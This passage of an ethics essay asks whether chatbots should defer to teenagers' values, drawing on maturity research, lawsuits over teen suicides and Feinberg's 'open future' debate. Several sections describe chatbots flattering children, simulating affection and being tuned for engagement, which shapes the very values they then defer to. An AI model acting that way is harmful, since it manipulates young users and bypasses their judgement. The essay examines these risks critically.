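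A 14-year-old who insists that she will always want to be a gamer is making a mistake that many 40-year-olds make about themselves. Nobody under 18 took part in the research, so it is unclear whether her mistake is bigger. People defer to adults even though adults' values change too. An assistant helps a 30-year-old open a restaurant even though he may be sick of cooking at 40, so a teenager's values shouldn't be dismissed just because they will probably change. But she has more reason than he does to be careful with choices she can't reverse, since her values are likely to change sooner.

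### From an average to one teenager

An assistant can't tell from these averages how mature a particular user is. Suppose the average 14-year-old scores half a standard deviation below the average adult on some test, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. About three in ten 14-year-olds would then outscore the average adult. Godwin's objection to age rules is persuasive because of this overlap.

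A young person who scores well on one task may not score well on another. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found that the correlation between a person's results on different measures averaged only about 0.26. Looking mature isn't a reliable sign of cognitive maturity either. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* describes a study that tested 141 children on self-control, risk-taking and recognizing emotions from early to late adolescence. On average, boys in advanced puberty were less mature on these tests than other boys and girls of the same age.

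Doctors sometimes need to assess an individual young person's capacity, but they have no dependable instrument for it. The 2025 article *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments* discusses a Spanish test of maturity that asks adolescents to reason about moral conflicts. The test's developers found no correlation between its scores and the opinions of parents and paediatricians. The test may be poor, the adults may be bad judges, or maturity may be several different things. A chatbot has even less information about a young user than a paediatrician has about a patient they have met.

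Talking to a chatbot also differs from a laboratory task in ways that could help or hurt a young person's decision. In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses the problem and gives everyone the same information, whereas the gamer decides what to tell the chatbot. She can leave out her failing chemistry grade and rephrase the question until she likes the answer. But she can also ask it to explain the odds five times without embarrassment, which might leave her better informed than any participant in Weithorn and Campbell's study.

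### Different ages for different decisions

Icenogle and colleagues conclude that the law could reasonably set a lower age for decisions that depend mostly on calm reasoning and a higher one for those that depend mostly on self-restraint. In medical ethics, the individual's capacity also matters. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 article, describes capacity as a matter of degree that varies with the decision, so a young person may be able to make one medical choice but not another. Doctors still usually have to reach a yes-or-no judgment. In England, for example, they decide whether a patient under 16 is "Gillick competent", meaning mature enough to consent to a particular treatment.

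This fits the evidence better than any single age of competence, and a chatbot is freer than a doctor to act on it, because it rarely has to give one answer to a whole plan. The gamer's plan contains several decisions. At 14 she can probably understand how few players earn a living if someone explains it clearly, so there is little reason to withhold the figures or discount her view of them. Entering a holiday tournament takes very little maturity. Dropping science is a harder decision, because being good at statistics doesn't mean she can predict what she will want at 18. If she wants to email the school about it at midnight, after a row with her father, her state of mind may matter more than her age.

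## Can a chatbot defer to values it is helping to form?

Telling the gamer to wait until morning allows for the effect of her mood on her ambition, but not for the chatbot's own influence. Suppose she has talked to the same chatbot about gaming most evenings since the spring. It praised her first tournament result, asked how practice was going and suggested players to watch. By autumn she wants to drop science, and the chatbot can find plenty of support for the plan in what she has told it. Some of that enthusiasm began with the chatbot, so deferring to her would partly mean deferring to its own influence, and the same is true of any assistant that helps to form a child's values.

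An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the girl's interest in a gaming career starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistant tries to match her enthusiasm but always sounds one point more enthusiastic than she is, and each conversation moves her a tenth of the way toward its level. After 30 conversations her interest is at 8. An assistant that always sounded one point less enthusiastic would bring her down to 2. Both assistants stayed close to her view in every conversation, and both could truthfully claim to be following what she wanted. But what she ends up wanting depends on which assistant she talked to, so her final wishes can't show which one served her better.

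The same thing can happen to adults. But the accountant who thought of entering a monastery had been shaped by 40 years of other influences when he asked, while a 14-year-old has fewer settled views to weigh against the assistant's.

A flat reply to an excited 14-year-old also influences her, so the assistant can't avoid the problem by staying neutral. It can look for signs of her values that don't come from their conversations. It might ask whether she wanted this before they first discussed it, what her friends think, and whether she still wants it after two weeks without talking to anyone about it. Edelman and colleagues' test of whether she would endorse the change on reflection works less well if she does most of her reflecting with the chatbot.

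### How conversation could change what a child wants

The simplest way for a chatbot to shape a child's values is to agree with her. If it approves of whatever she proposes, she becomes more confident without learning whether the proposal is any good. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) quotes the worry that someone who gets "full satisfaction on everything" has no obstacles to learn from. The quote is commentary rather than a research finding, but legislators share the concern, and New York's new law includes a ban on flattery. A chatbot can also agree with a child's low opinion of herself, which is more dangerous than agreeing with her career plan.

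Memory makes a chatbot's influence more personal. If the gamer mentions in March that her father never listens, a chatbot that stores the remark can draw on it in October to describe gaming as the first thing she has chosen for herself. This might be perceptive, or it might revive a grievance she had forgotten. The chatbot knows only what she typed, so it may have missed her making up with her father, which a friend would have seen. But memory can also reduce the circularity, for instance if the chatbot reminds her that she was enjoying chemistry in June.

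A child may also give a chatbot's opinions extra weight because she thinks it cares about her. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, interviewed by Stanford University (2025), describes companion chatbots that tell users things like "I think we're soulmates". She thinks this has an especially strong effect on young people, whose decision-making and emotional regulation are still developing. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions. A girl who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may not want to disappoint it by giving up a plan they made together.

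Companies may also design chatbots for longer use. If a company judges a chatbot by how long people talk to it, it has a reason to favor replies that keep a child talking, whether or not they help her. Even if the company doesn't care what she values, an interest she can discuss with the chatbot every evening is better for usage than one that takes her to a swimming club. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues against making engagement the main goal of companion design because time spent with a companion can look like success while it displaces time with other people.

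### Helping her think or bypassing her thinking

Every adviser influences the person who asks, so an assistant that avoided all influence could not give advice. Some influence helps a child think, because it gives her something to examine and works only if she finds it convincing. If an assistant shows a child who wants to be a professional gamer how few players earn a living, she can check the figures or argue that her game is different. Other influence bypasses her thinking, because it would work equally well without a good reason behind it. Telling her she was born to compete, for example, would have the same effect on a player with no talent.

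A useful test is whether the assistant would still influence her if she knew how it was doing so. She would have no reason to discount the salary figures if she learned that the assistant chose them because they are relevant to her aim. But "I'm proud of you" would mean much less to her if she learned that the assistant says it to every child because children who hear it come back the next day.

This test doesn't settle every case. A nervous player who hears that her results have improved for three years gets both evidence and encouragement. An assistant can also mislead her with true statements by telling her about ten teenage champions and leaving out the players who failed.

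Ordinary upbringing often fails the test as well. Parents sing, pray, praise and frown long before a child can assess a reason. At six, the gamer may have cared about the pharmacy's customers because her mother knew them all by name, not because anyone argued her into it. If all such influence were manipulation, everyone's values would be the product of manipulation, and calling something manipulation would no longer imply that it was wrong. A child needs some values before she can examine any, and parents who supply them are not bypassing a judgement she has already formed.

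Parents also tend to shape a child's values openly. The child knows what they believe, watches them act on it and hears other relatives disagree. A chatbot's influence is harder for a child to see. Parents have to live with the result, too, and most have the lasting commitment to the child that Schroeder asks for.

Parents can manipulate too. A father who stops speaking for days whenever his daughter mentions gaming may get his way without giving a reason. A companion chatbot that acts hurt when she logs off puts similar pressure on her. But a chatbot that asks her what she would miss about science does what a good teacher would do.

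### What families have alleged in court

The best-known evidence about chatbots and teenagers comes from lawsuits over suicides. Most of their claims concern safety, and nearly all are still allegations.

Character.AI lets users talk with chatbots that play invented or real people. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a television character. She also alleged that the relationship made him withdraw from his family and that the company failed to respond properly when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, who had returned to work at Google. Google has said it had no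 role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya brought a similar suit over the death of her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta. She alleged that Juliana had confided suicidal thoughts to a Character.AI chatbot.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The Montoya case appears to be among them. The Florida filing, quoted by Gulf News in *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, describes "a mediated settlement in principle", which still needed final documents and court approval. The parties did not disclose the terms. A settlement ends a claim without deciding it, so these agreements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Character.AI had already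 stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, acknowledging "questions that have been raised" about teenagers and the technology without admitting that it had caused harm.

By October 2026, Garcia's suit had been settled, and the company had just entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer through a court-supervised sale (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A teenager who had confided in one of its characters had no say in who would own the company next.

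The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They say their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicidal thoughts. They allege that the product was defective, that it gave him harmful instructions, and that the company put profit ahead of children's safety. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and points to terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide. It also says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people he had turned to for help ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The chat logs OpenAI cites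 are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account. There seems to have been no ruling or settlement since.

A newer suit comes closest to the problem of circular deference. In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI and Altman over his death that April. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helps represent the family, announced the case with two others against OpenAI. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the parents' account. For nearly three years, he used ChatGPT only occasionally, for subjects such as homework and hiking routes. Then he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him from the Stoics toward Nietzsche and nihilism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They also allege that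 it failed to alert them when he asked it directly about ending his life. No court has tested these allegations.

Plenty of readers go from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche without coming to harm, so the sequence of books proves little. Whether ChatGPT should have deferred to the boy's values depends on which of them was leading the conversation. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only answered what he asked, and his parents could reply that each answer prompted his next question. Both could be right, and even with a complete log, it might not be possible to separate his curiosity from the chatbot's influence. Either way, the company has a duty to help a 15-year-old who asks about ending his life.

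### What researchers have measured in minors

*I am here for you* (2025), a controlled experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang, offers some evidence about simulated attachment. The researchers had 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, read two short conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke warmly, saying that it cared and would always listen. In the other, it gave similar advice in an informational tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Of the 253 children whose preferences were analysed, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% the plainer one, and 19% liked them equally. Parents also preferred the warm chatbot, but less strongly, by 53% to 29%.

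The chatbot's style had its clearest effect on emotional closeness. Children rated the warm chatbot 3.62 out of 5 and the plain one 2.83, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Style accounted for about a quarter of the variation in closeness once the analysis set other factors aside (partial eta squared = 0.25). Partial eta squared was only 0.04 for liking the chatbot and about 0.02 for trusting it and for finding it human-like. Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two equally helpful, but this is less certain because the warm chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.88. That gap was wider than the one for trust and narrowly missed statistical significance.

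The children who preferred the warm chatbot also had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. Both differences exceeded half a standard deviation, but only about 35 children preferred the plain chatbot. The plain chatbot also referred to itself in the third person, so some children may simply have disliked its stilted prose. More importantly, the children read someone else's conversations, in a survey that took about 15 minutes. The experiment measured first impressions and could not show whether months of warm replies change what a child wants.

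In a larger survey, University of Ottawa researchers found that 21% of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships. According to the university's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 57.7% of those students met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. They were still 26% more likely to meet the criteria after the researchers accounted for loneliness, use of chatbots for schoolwork and other factors. Because the researchers surveyed each student only once, they can't tell whether distress leads young people to chatbots or chatbots add to the distress.

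*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used online posts to study teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. Its researchers screened 895,600 posts from 260 online communities and took quotations from 3,930 of those posts. Such posts can show how people describe a dependence they worry about, but not how common it is, since contented users have less reason to post. ASU News reported in June 2026 that researchers were still recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for a study that would follow their digital interactions and mental health for 18 months.

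None of this research measured children's values before and after they used a chatbot, and there seems to be no evidence that chatbots change minors' values. The circularity is therefore a plausible worry but hasn't been demonstrated. Researchers could test for it by giving teenagers the kind of values survey that Vecchione and colleagues used, randomly assigning them to a warmer or plainer assistant, and repeating the survey a year later. They would need a large sample, because teenagers' values change anyway and a small effect would be hard to detect.

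Longer studies have followed adults, but their results may not apply to children, and they measured well-being and social life, not values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start also used it more for companionship and confided in it more at the follow-up. This sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Through this indirect link, a person who started one standard deviation higher in intensity would be expected to have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower at the follow-up. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. The researchers attribute the association mostly to less time spent with people in person, but they measured that time only at the follow-up, so unhappier people may have been seeing others less for other reasons.

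A randomised trial that was not designed to study minors found even less cause for alarm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants. The word games were more habit-forming. Three weeks may be too short to show either harm or benefit from something a teenager might use for years.

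### What a teenager may gain

The same features that give chatbots influence can make them useful. A 13-year-old who is ashamed of a question can ask a chatbot without having to see anyone's reaction, and it will answer at two in the morning. Earlier research cited in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* found that companions can make it easier to confide, relieve loneliness for a while and help users explore their identity. Users can also rehearse difficult conversations with them. The gamer could practise telling her father about her plan while the chatbot raises his likely objections, and she might find one she can't answer.

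Such practice can lead a child back to other people. In both conversations that Kim and colleagues scripted for their experiment, the student ends by planning to speak to her group the next day. Because they scripted this ending, it shows only that a warm chatbot can give such advice, not that children follow it. But it suggests that a developer can make a chatbot kind and still have it send a child back to her classmates.

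Isolated teenagers probably have the most to gain and the most to lose from a warm chatbot. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the children who preferred the warm chatbot tended to have poorer relationships at home. If nobody at home listens, a patient chatbot may be better than nothing, but it may also make it easier for a child to stop looking for a person who will listen. An assistant could respond kindly to such a child without claiming to love or need her, and help her work out which adult she might talk to.

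A chatbot can also introduce a child to views she doesn't hear at home. A boy in a devout family can ask what other religions teach, and the pharmacist's daughter can learn about jobs her parents have never considered. These conversations also influence children, and their parents may not welcome that. But if the assistant refuses to discuss anything a child's family hasn't raised, the family will have more influence over the child's values. The assistant can give the pharmacist's daughter several serious views and the reasons for each, including her parents' reasons for wanting her in the pharmacy. She can then discuss the question with people who know her.

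## Does a child have a right to an open future?

When an assistant tells the pharmacist's daughter about jobs her parents have never mentioned, she can imagine more lives for herself. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, thought adults owed children something like this, and argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that nobody should settle the important choices of a child's life before she can make them herself. The idea appeals to anyone writing rules for a chatbot, because the assistant would keep both gaming and her parents' pharmacy possible for the girl and let her decide as an adult, instead of having to choose between them itself.

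### Rights held in trust

Feinberg sorted moral rights by who can hold them, as Joseph Millum explains in his critique of Feinberg's argument, *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014). Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Other rights, such as the right to practise the religion of one's choice, belong only to adults who can govern themselves. Children have dependency rights to food, shelter and care, because they can't provide these for themselves. They also have rights-in-trust, Feinberg's term for adult freedoms that a child can't use yet but that others can already destroy.

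Feinberg's example is a two-month-old infant, who cannot walk but already has a right to walk down the public sidewalk. Anyone who cut off her legs would violate that right years before she could exercise it. Feinberg thought the same held for adult freedoms generally, including religion and work. He argued that other people must keep the child's options open "until he is a fully formed self-determining adult capable of deciding among them". He used "the right to an open future" as a name for all these rights-in-trust together.

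He based them on respect for the independence of the adult the child will become and on the child's well-being over her whole life. These two reasons usually support the same choices, but they can conflict. A girl whose parents steer her early into work that suits her may be very happy in it without ever having chosen it.

*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) points out that the trustee in this account protects the child partly from herself. The gamer's parents could close off gaming by forbidding it, but she could also close off pharmacy by giving up chemistry, and Feinberg's argument seems to count against both.

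### The Amish children of Green County

Much of the debate about open futures goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three Amish parents in Green County stopped sending their children after the eighth grade, at 14 and 15, and the county court fined each parent $5. The parents accepted that their children needed reading, writing and arithmetic to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. But they believed that high school would draw the children into a competitive, worldly way of life just when they should be learning farm work and preparing for adult baptism.

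The Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that one or two more years of school would add little for children whom the community was already training, and that forcing them to attend would gravely endanger the practice of the Amish religion. Wisconsin argued that an exemption could let parents deny their children an intelligent choice between Amish life and the outside world. Burger answered that the same could be said of every church school below college level, and that two compulsory years of high school would "in large measure influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child".

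Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case close. Most Amish children might want their parents' rural life, he wrote, but others might want to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers or historians, which would require formal training. He thought the state could legitimately try to give children an option besides the life they already knew. He joined the majority because eight years of school had largely met that aim, and he said the case would be very different if the Amish had refused all schooling.

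Justice William O. Douglas wrote a partial dissent because only one of the three children had testified about her own views. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, had said that her religion was her only reason for leaving school, so Douglas accepted the result in her family's case. He wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear from the other two, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, before their parents got an exemption. A child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish, he wrote, and the decision put the child's future at risk rather than the parents'. The majority replied that only the parents faced prosecution. It left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school and the parents refused.

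Douglas mainly wanted adults to listen to what the children wanted now, while Feinberg wanted to preserve choices for later. Frieda's testimony was enough for Douglas, but it would not be enough for someone who thinks a 15-year-old raised among the Amish can't yet speak for the woman she will be at 25. An assistant that helps the gamer because she is thoughtful and has made up her mind is close to Douglas's view, and one that encourages her to keep up science in case she changes her mind is close to Feinberg's.

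Accounts of Feinberg's essay differ on whether he accepted the decision, though his theory suggests he would have opposed it. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* presents him as disputing that the decision was ethical, because the Amish were severely narrowing their children's careers. Bandman writes that he accepted the outcome because he thought two years of school made a minor difference to the children and possibly a crucial one to the sect. Both report that he preferred White's opinion to Burger's, so he probably accepted the result on narrow grounds and disliked most of the reasoning.

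Bandman finds this inconsistent with Feinberg's wish to maximise a child's chances. He asks how many pupils who miss the ninth and tenth grades return for the eleventh and twelfth, which they normally need for college. If few do, those two years strongly affect a child's chances. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom. But people also disagree about what counts as good development. An education expert told the trial court that Amish learning by doing was "ideal" for the roles Amish children would have as adults.

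### As many options as possible, or enough

Feinberg was inconsistent about how open a future has to be. In one passage he wanted education to send a child into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible", but in another he objected only to conduct that closes "certain key options". Millum distinguishes strong, moderate and weak readings of the right.

On the strong reading, adults must protect, as far as feasible, every option that the grown child would be free to choose. This rule can't settle the gamer's case, because keeping pharmacy fully open requires her to study science seriously now, which she can't do if professional gaming really demands full-time practice at 14. An assistant following the strong reading would have reason to object whatever she did. It might also tell her parents that they owe her a coach, a chemistry tutor and the violin lessons she gave up at nine,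 to keep those options open too.

On the moderate reading, a child has a right only to a reasonable range of options and the skills to pursue them. Millum finds that most philosophers who cite Feinberg mean this version. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors say parents must leave a child with a range of opportunities, the skills for a reasonable number of them, and the judgement to choose between them. A girl who drops science but keeps mathematics, English and a language could still become a lawyer, a teacher or an accountant. An assistant following this reading would help her check which options she would still have. It might agree to her dropping science if she stays in school, but resist if she wants to leave school altogether. It would be equally wary of parents who would pay only for a pharmacy degree.

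On the weak reading, the right protects only the development of her capacity to choose. Neither giving up chemistry nor becoming a pharmacist damages that capacity, so the assistant could help with either. It would have grounds to object only to something more drastic, such as an upbringing so controlling that she never learned to think for herself. Hardly anyone disputes that children are owed this much, so the weak reading settles very few real arguments.

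### Where the argument breaks down

Millum thinks Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading whether or not Feinberg intended it. The method starts with a freedom that adults have, such as choosing an occupation, and asks what a person needs in order to use it. Adults must then preserve all of that for the child. The method provides no basis for including medicine but excluding professional gaming, so leaving anything out requires a further principle.

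Millum then criticises the comparison with the infant's legs. Cutting off a child's legs is an assault on her now and would be wrong even if she were never going to walk, so the example can't show that a right to walk later explains the wrong. She also loses the capacity to walk, which is much worse than losing access to particular walks. Millum thinks the legal scholar Dena Davis's similar example, about sterilising a young child, misleads in the same way. He illustrates the difference between a capacity and an option with the right to own property, which a person can have without being entitled to any particular house. At most, these examples could support the weak reading. A girl who drops chemistry can still learn it at 20, though doing so will probably take time and money.

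Millum also sets out the more formal argument that Feinberg seems to have had in mind. Adults have rights that protect certain choices, so other people may not make those choices for them without a very strong justification. A child will have these rights when she grows up. Therefore nobody may make those choices for her now. Millum says this conclusion does not follow, because respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A young child is not yet autonomous, so she makes no autonomous decisions for others to respect.

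A defender of Feinberg could answer that people often do things now that wrong someone later. A man who digs a pit on a footpath tonight wrongs the woman who falls into it tomorrow. In the same way, parents might wrong a 25-year-old by what they did when she was 10. This seems right, but it supports Feinberg only if the 25-year-old has a claim to what she has lost. The walker has a right not to be injured, but it is much less clear that a 25-year-old has a right to have learned chemistry at 14. The reply therefore assumes the kind of claim that Feinberg's argument was supposed to establish.

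The strong reading would also ask far too much of parents. Adults are free to publish newspapers and broadcast their political opinions, but no parent or state could give every 18-year-old the means to do so. Reading the right as a ban on closing options, with no duty to supply them, avoids that expense but would forbid choices that seem acceptable. Millum imagines a father who can have his daughter baptised for free into a local sect that admits only people baptised as infants. If he declines, he closes that religion to her for good. Millum also imagines a mother who takes a better job in a city where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. Few people would say that either parent had violated their child's rights.

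That leaves the moderate reading, which Millum finds plausible, though he objects that it doesn't specify which options to protect. He accepts the defense that freedom to choose is worth little without something worth choosing, but this means people must work out which options matter, and how many are enough, before they can say what the right contains. Feinberg had promised instead to derive children's claims from adult freedoms that almost everyone accepts. On the moderate reading, people who disagree about whether science careers are especially valuable will also disagree about whether the gamer must keep chemistry, and both sides will cite her right to an open future.

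In a later article, *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum goes further and denies that there is any distinctive right of this kind, whether to be left alone or to receive help. He thinks that when claims made in its name are justified, the child's interests or her other, uncontroversial rights justify them. This fits the gamer's case well. An assistant can tell her that she may change her mind, that chemistry would be hard to make up later, and that few players earn a living. Adding that she has a right to an open future would not strengthen these reasons.

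### Persuading a child is different from closing a door

Parents influence which options a child chooses as well as which options she has. Feinberg seems to have been ambivalent about parents shaping her choices. He expected them to pass on their values by example and teaching. But he also thought a child contributes most to her own character when parents follow her natural inclinations from the start, and he imagined an ideal state exposing her to as wide and random a mix of influences as possible. Millum replies that most people would criticise parents who left a child to work out for herself whether cruelty was wrong. Children can also benefit from going against their inclinations, as when a lazy child exercises or a shy one meets people.

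More importantly, adults' rights do not protect them from persuasion. A friend who talks someone out of drinking whisky by explaining the risk of cancer changes her preferences without violating her rights. If a child's right to an open future only holds her adult rights in trust, it can't forbid people to persuade her either. Hypnotising someone to remove her taste for whisky would normally be wrong because of the method, not because it changes her preferences.

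If Millum is right, a chatbot that flatters the gamer into full-time training does not violate a right to an open future merely by changing what she wants. The objection has to be that flattery bypasses her judgement, which would be true even if the chatbot flattered her into pharmacy and every other career stayed available. A rule that only required assistants to preserve children's options would not address this objection.

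### Keeping one option often costs another

Claudia Mills objects, in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), that nobody can keep all of a child's options open. Time limits those options as well as money. A child who spends ten hours a week on the violin can't spend the same hours swimming, and a child who spends an hour on each of many activities may not become good at any of them. Some options, including careers in concert music and possibly in gaming, are only open to people who committed to them early. A child also can't grow up once in a devout family and again in an atheist one, then compare the two.

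Mianna Lotz defends a version of the right in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006). According to Millum, she holds that parents must help to provide a range of feasible and valuable options, and must develop the child's ability to find information, reflect critically and think independently. This avoids the impossible demand that parents keep every option open. It also emphasises the child's own thinking, which a family can encourage whatever it believes. But deciding which options are "valuable" requires the judgements that Feinberg's argument was supposed to do without.

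Lotz says that if a child of atheist parents wants to attend a church meeting, her right to an open future means they should not stop her. Millum thinks respect for the child's present wishes explains this just as well. But if she had no interest in going, respect for her wishes would give her parents no reason to take her, whereas a right to a wide range of options might. Most people would probably be content for the parents to answer her questions honestly if she asked. A chatbot could do the same, and tell her what happens at a service without urging her to attend.

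A more modest proposal treats having choices later as one of a child's interests, alongside enjoying her childhood, belonging to her family and becoming good at something. Shamina's son loses something when the music lessons stop, and his mother should take that into account, but her job can outweigh it. The gamer's interest in keeping science open as an option is serious, though it would count for less if she were failing chemistry anyway and loved competing. This view is close to what Millum's later article implies, and it seems to ask less of the idea than Feinberg did. The drawback is that an interest is easier to argue away than a right. Parents who badly want a successor for the pharmacy may always find something that outweighs their daughter's other options.

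### Whether openness takes sides

Feinberg offered the open future as an alternative to teaching children a single view of how to live, but Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing* that it isn't a real alternative. If it were, a chatbot company could adopt it without judging between the Amish, the pharmacists and the gamers.

Ebels-Duggan takes the relevant kind of openness to be psychological. An option is open to people only if they can take it seriously as a life for themselves. Amish parents want their children to accept Amish life willingly, but they try to make the alternatives unthinkable. She points out that all good parents make something unthinkable, such as the idea that other people don't matter, and nobody accuses them of narrowing their child's future. So parents have to decide which possibilities to keep open and which to close, and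 they can only decide by their own view of what is worthwhile. Liberal parents keep many religions open because they think several are acceptable, or because they are unsure. Amish parents are sure, so they believe they are denying the child nothing of value.

So critics of the Amish have to say that the parents are mistaken in believing Amish life is the only good one, and not just that they teach a particular outlook. The critics may well be right. But a state that intervenes on this ground claims authority over what children learn about the good life, and Ebels-Duggan thinks that is much harder to defend than protecting children's autonomy.

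Counting a child's options does not settle which future is more open. Modern society offers far more careers than an Amish settlement, but it does not offer Amish life. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, told the trial court in *Yoder* that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their communities. If he was right, two years of high school would have made it easier for Frieda Yoder to become a physicist but harder for anyone to remain Amish. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* raises the same doubt about parents' genetic choices for their children, asking what makes one future more open than another and whether closing off some choices might be good.

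*Hasidic Yeshivas and Children's Rights* (Davis, 2024) describes private religious schools in New York and New Jersey where ultra-Orthodox Jewish boys get too little English and secular education, which makes it hard for them to leave their communities as adults. Suppose one of these boys, aged 13, asks a chatbot whether mathematics is worth his time. If the chatbot tells him to learn some so that he can choose his own life later, it takes a position his parents reject. That may be good advice, but the developer should not describe it as neutral.

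Some writers have looked for a version of the right that such parents could accept. Scott Altman's *Reinterpreting the Right to an Open Future* (2017) bases it on authenticity instead of autonomy, and uses separatist ultra-Orthodox families as its main example. Parents who see no value in choosing one's own way of life may still value authenticity. A father may want his son's prayers to be sincere, for example, and be troubled by the thought of the boy praying without conviction for 50 years because he can't earn a living anywhere else. He might therefore agree to let his son learn some English and mathematics. But the argument won't persuade him if he thinks that sincerity comes from practice and that doubts pass. And if authenticity means living in keeping with who one is, this version of the right seems to offer little to a son who fits in well at home but would have flourished elsewhere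 too.

A right to leave one's community is more limited than a right to an open future. *The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild, 2025) traces such a right to *Yoder* itself and describes it as the ability both to leave an insular religious community and to enter another. In *Bixler v. Superior Court* (2022), a California appeals court held that people have a constitutional right to leave a religion, and refused to make a former Scientologist take future disputes to Scientology arbitration. This legal right doesn't guarantee a wide choice of careers, but a person can hardly join a new community without speaking its language or knowing that it exists. Even this minimum isn't neutral, since a community could hold that nobody should leave, but it is much less contentious than the claim that every child should be able to become an astronaut.

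### Steps that are hard to take back

Most of these objections don't defeat the case for caution about irreversible decisions. Feinberg wanted adults to postpone such decisions until the child "reaches maturity and is legally capable of making them himself" (quoted in *Is selecting better than modifying?*).

Doctors already apply something like this to genetic tests for diseases that begin in adulthood. According to *Predictive Genetic Testing of Children for Adult-Onset Conditions*, professional bodies have mostly advised waiting until the child can decide, unless the test has some current medical benefit, since the UK Clinical Genetics Society published its guidance in 1994. A girl who learns at eight that she carries the gene for such a disease can't later choose not to know. If no treatment would start before adulthood, she loses little by waiting. Protecting her open future isn't the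 only reason to delay. *Ethics in genetic counselling* adds that an early test takes away her privacy and may lead her parents to treat her differently from her siblings. *Pediatric predictive testing to inform preimplantation genetic testing*, which discusses a family that wanted a child tested to help them plan another pregnancy, recommends judging such requests case by case.

The gamer's choice is less clear-cut. Unlike learning a test result, dropping science could be reversed, perhaps with an extra year of study. Waiting could also hurt her chances of joining a team if teams recruit players young. An assistant that always advised delay would favour her parents' plan for pharmacy, because that plan can wait until she is 18 and gaming may not.

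The assistant could instead help her find out how hard each step would be to undo. She can ask her school whether a pupil who drops science at 14 may rejoin the class at 15, a pharmacy course whether it takes students who qualified late, and a gaming team at what age it signs players. If the school would take her back after a year, the assistant has much less reason to hesitate over helping her. If it wouldn't, the assistant should make sure she knows that before helping her write to the school. Her parents should also know what they would be closing off if they made her wait. The assistant can do all this without deciding whether gaming or pharmacy is the better life, but how much a hard-to-reverse step should count against a child's settled wish still depends on the rule for resolving conflicts between her and her parents.

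## Where does parents' authority over a child's values come from, and where does it end?

The gamer's parents might answer every argument about chemistry with "because we're your parents". Most people accept that answer about bedtimes, but it is less clear that it settles what career a daughter should want. In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, the political philosopher Adam Swift raises the same question about religion. He asks why parents may raise their own children in their religion when nobody thinks they may do so with another family's child.

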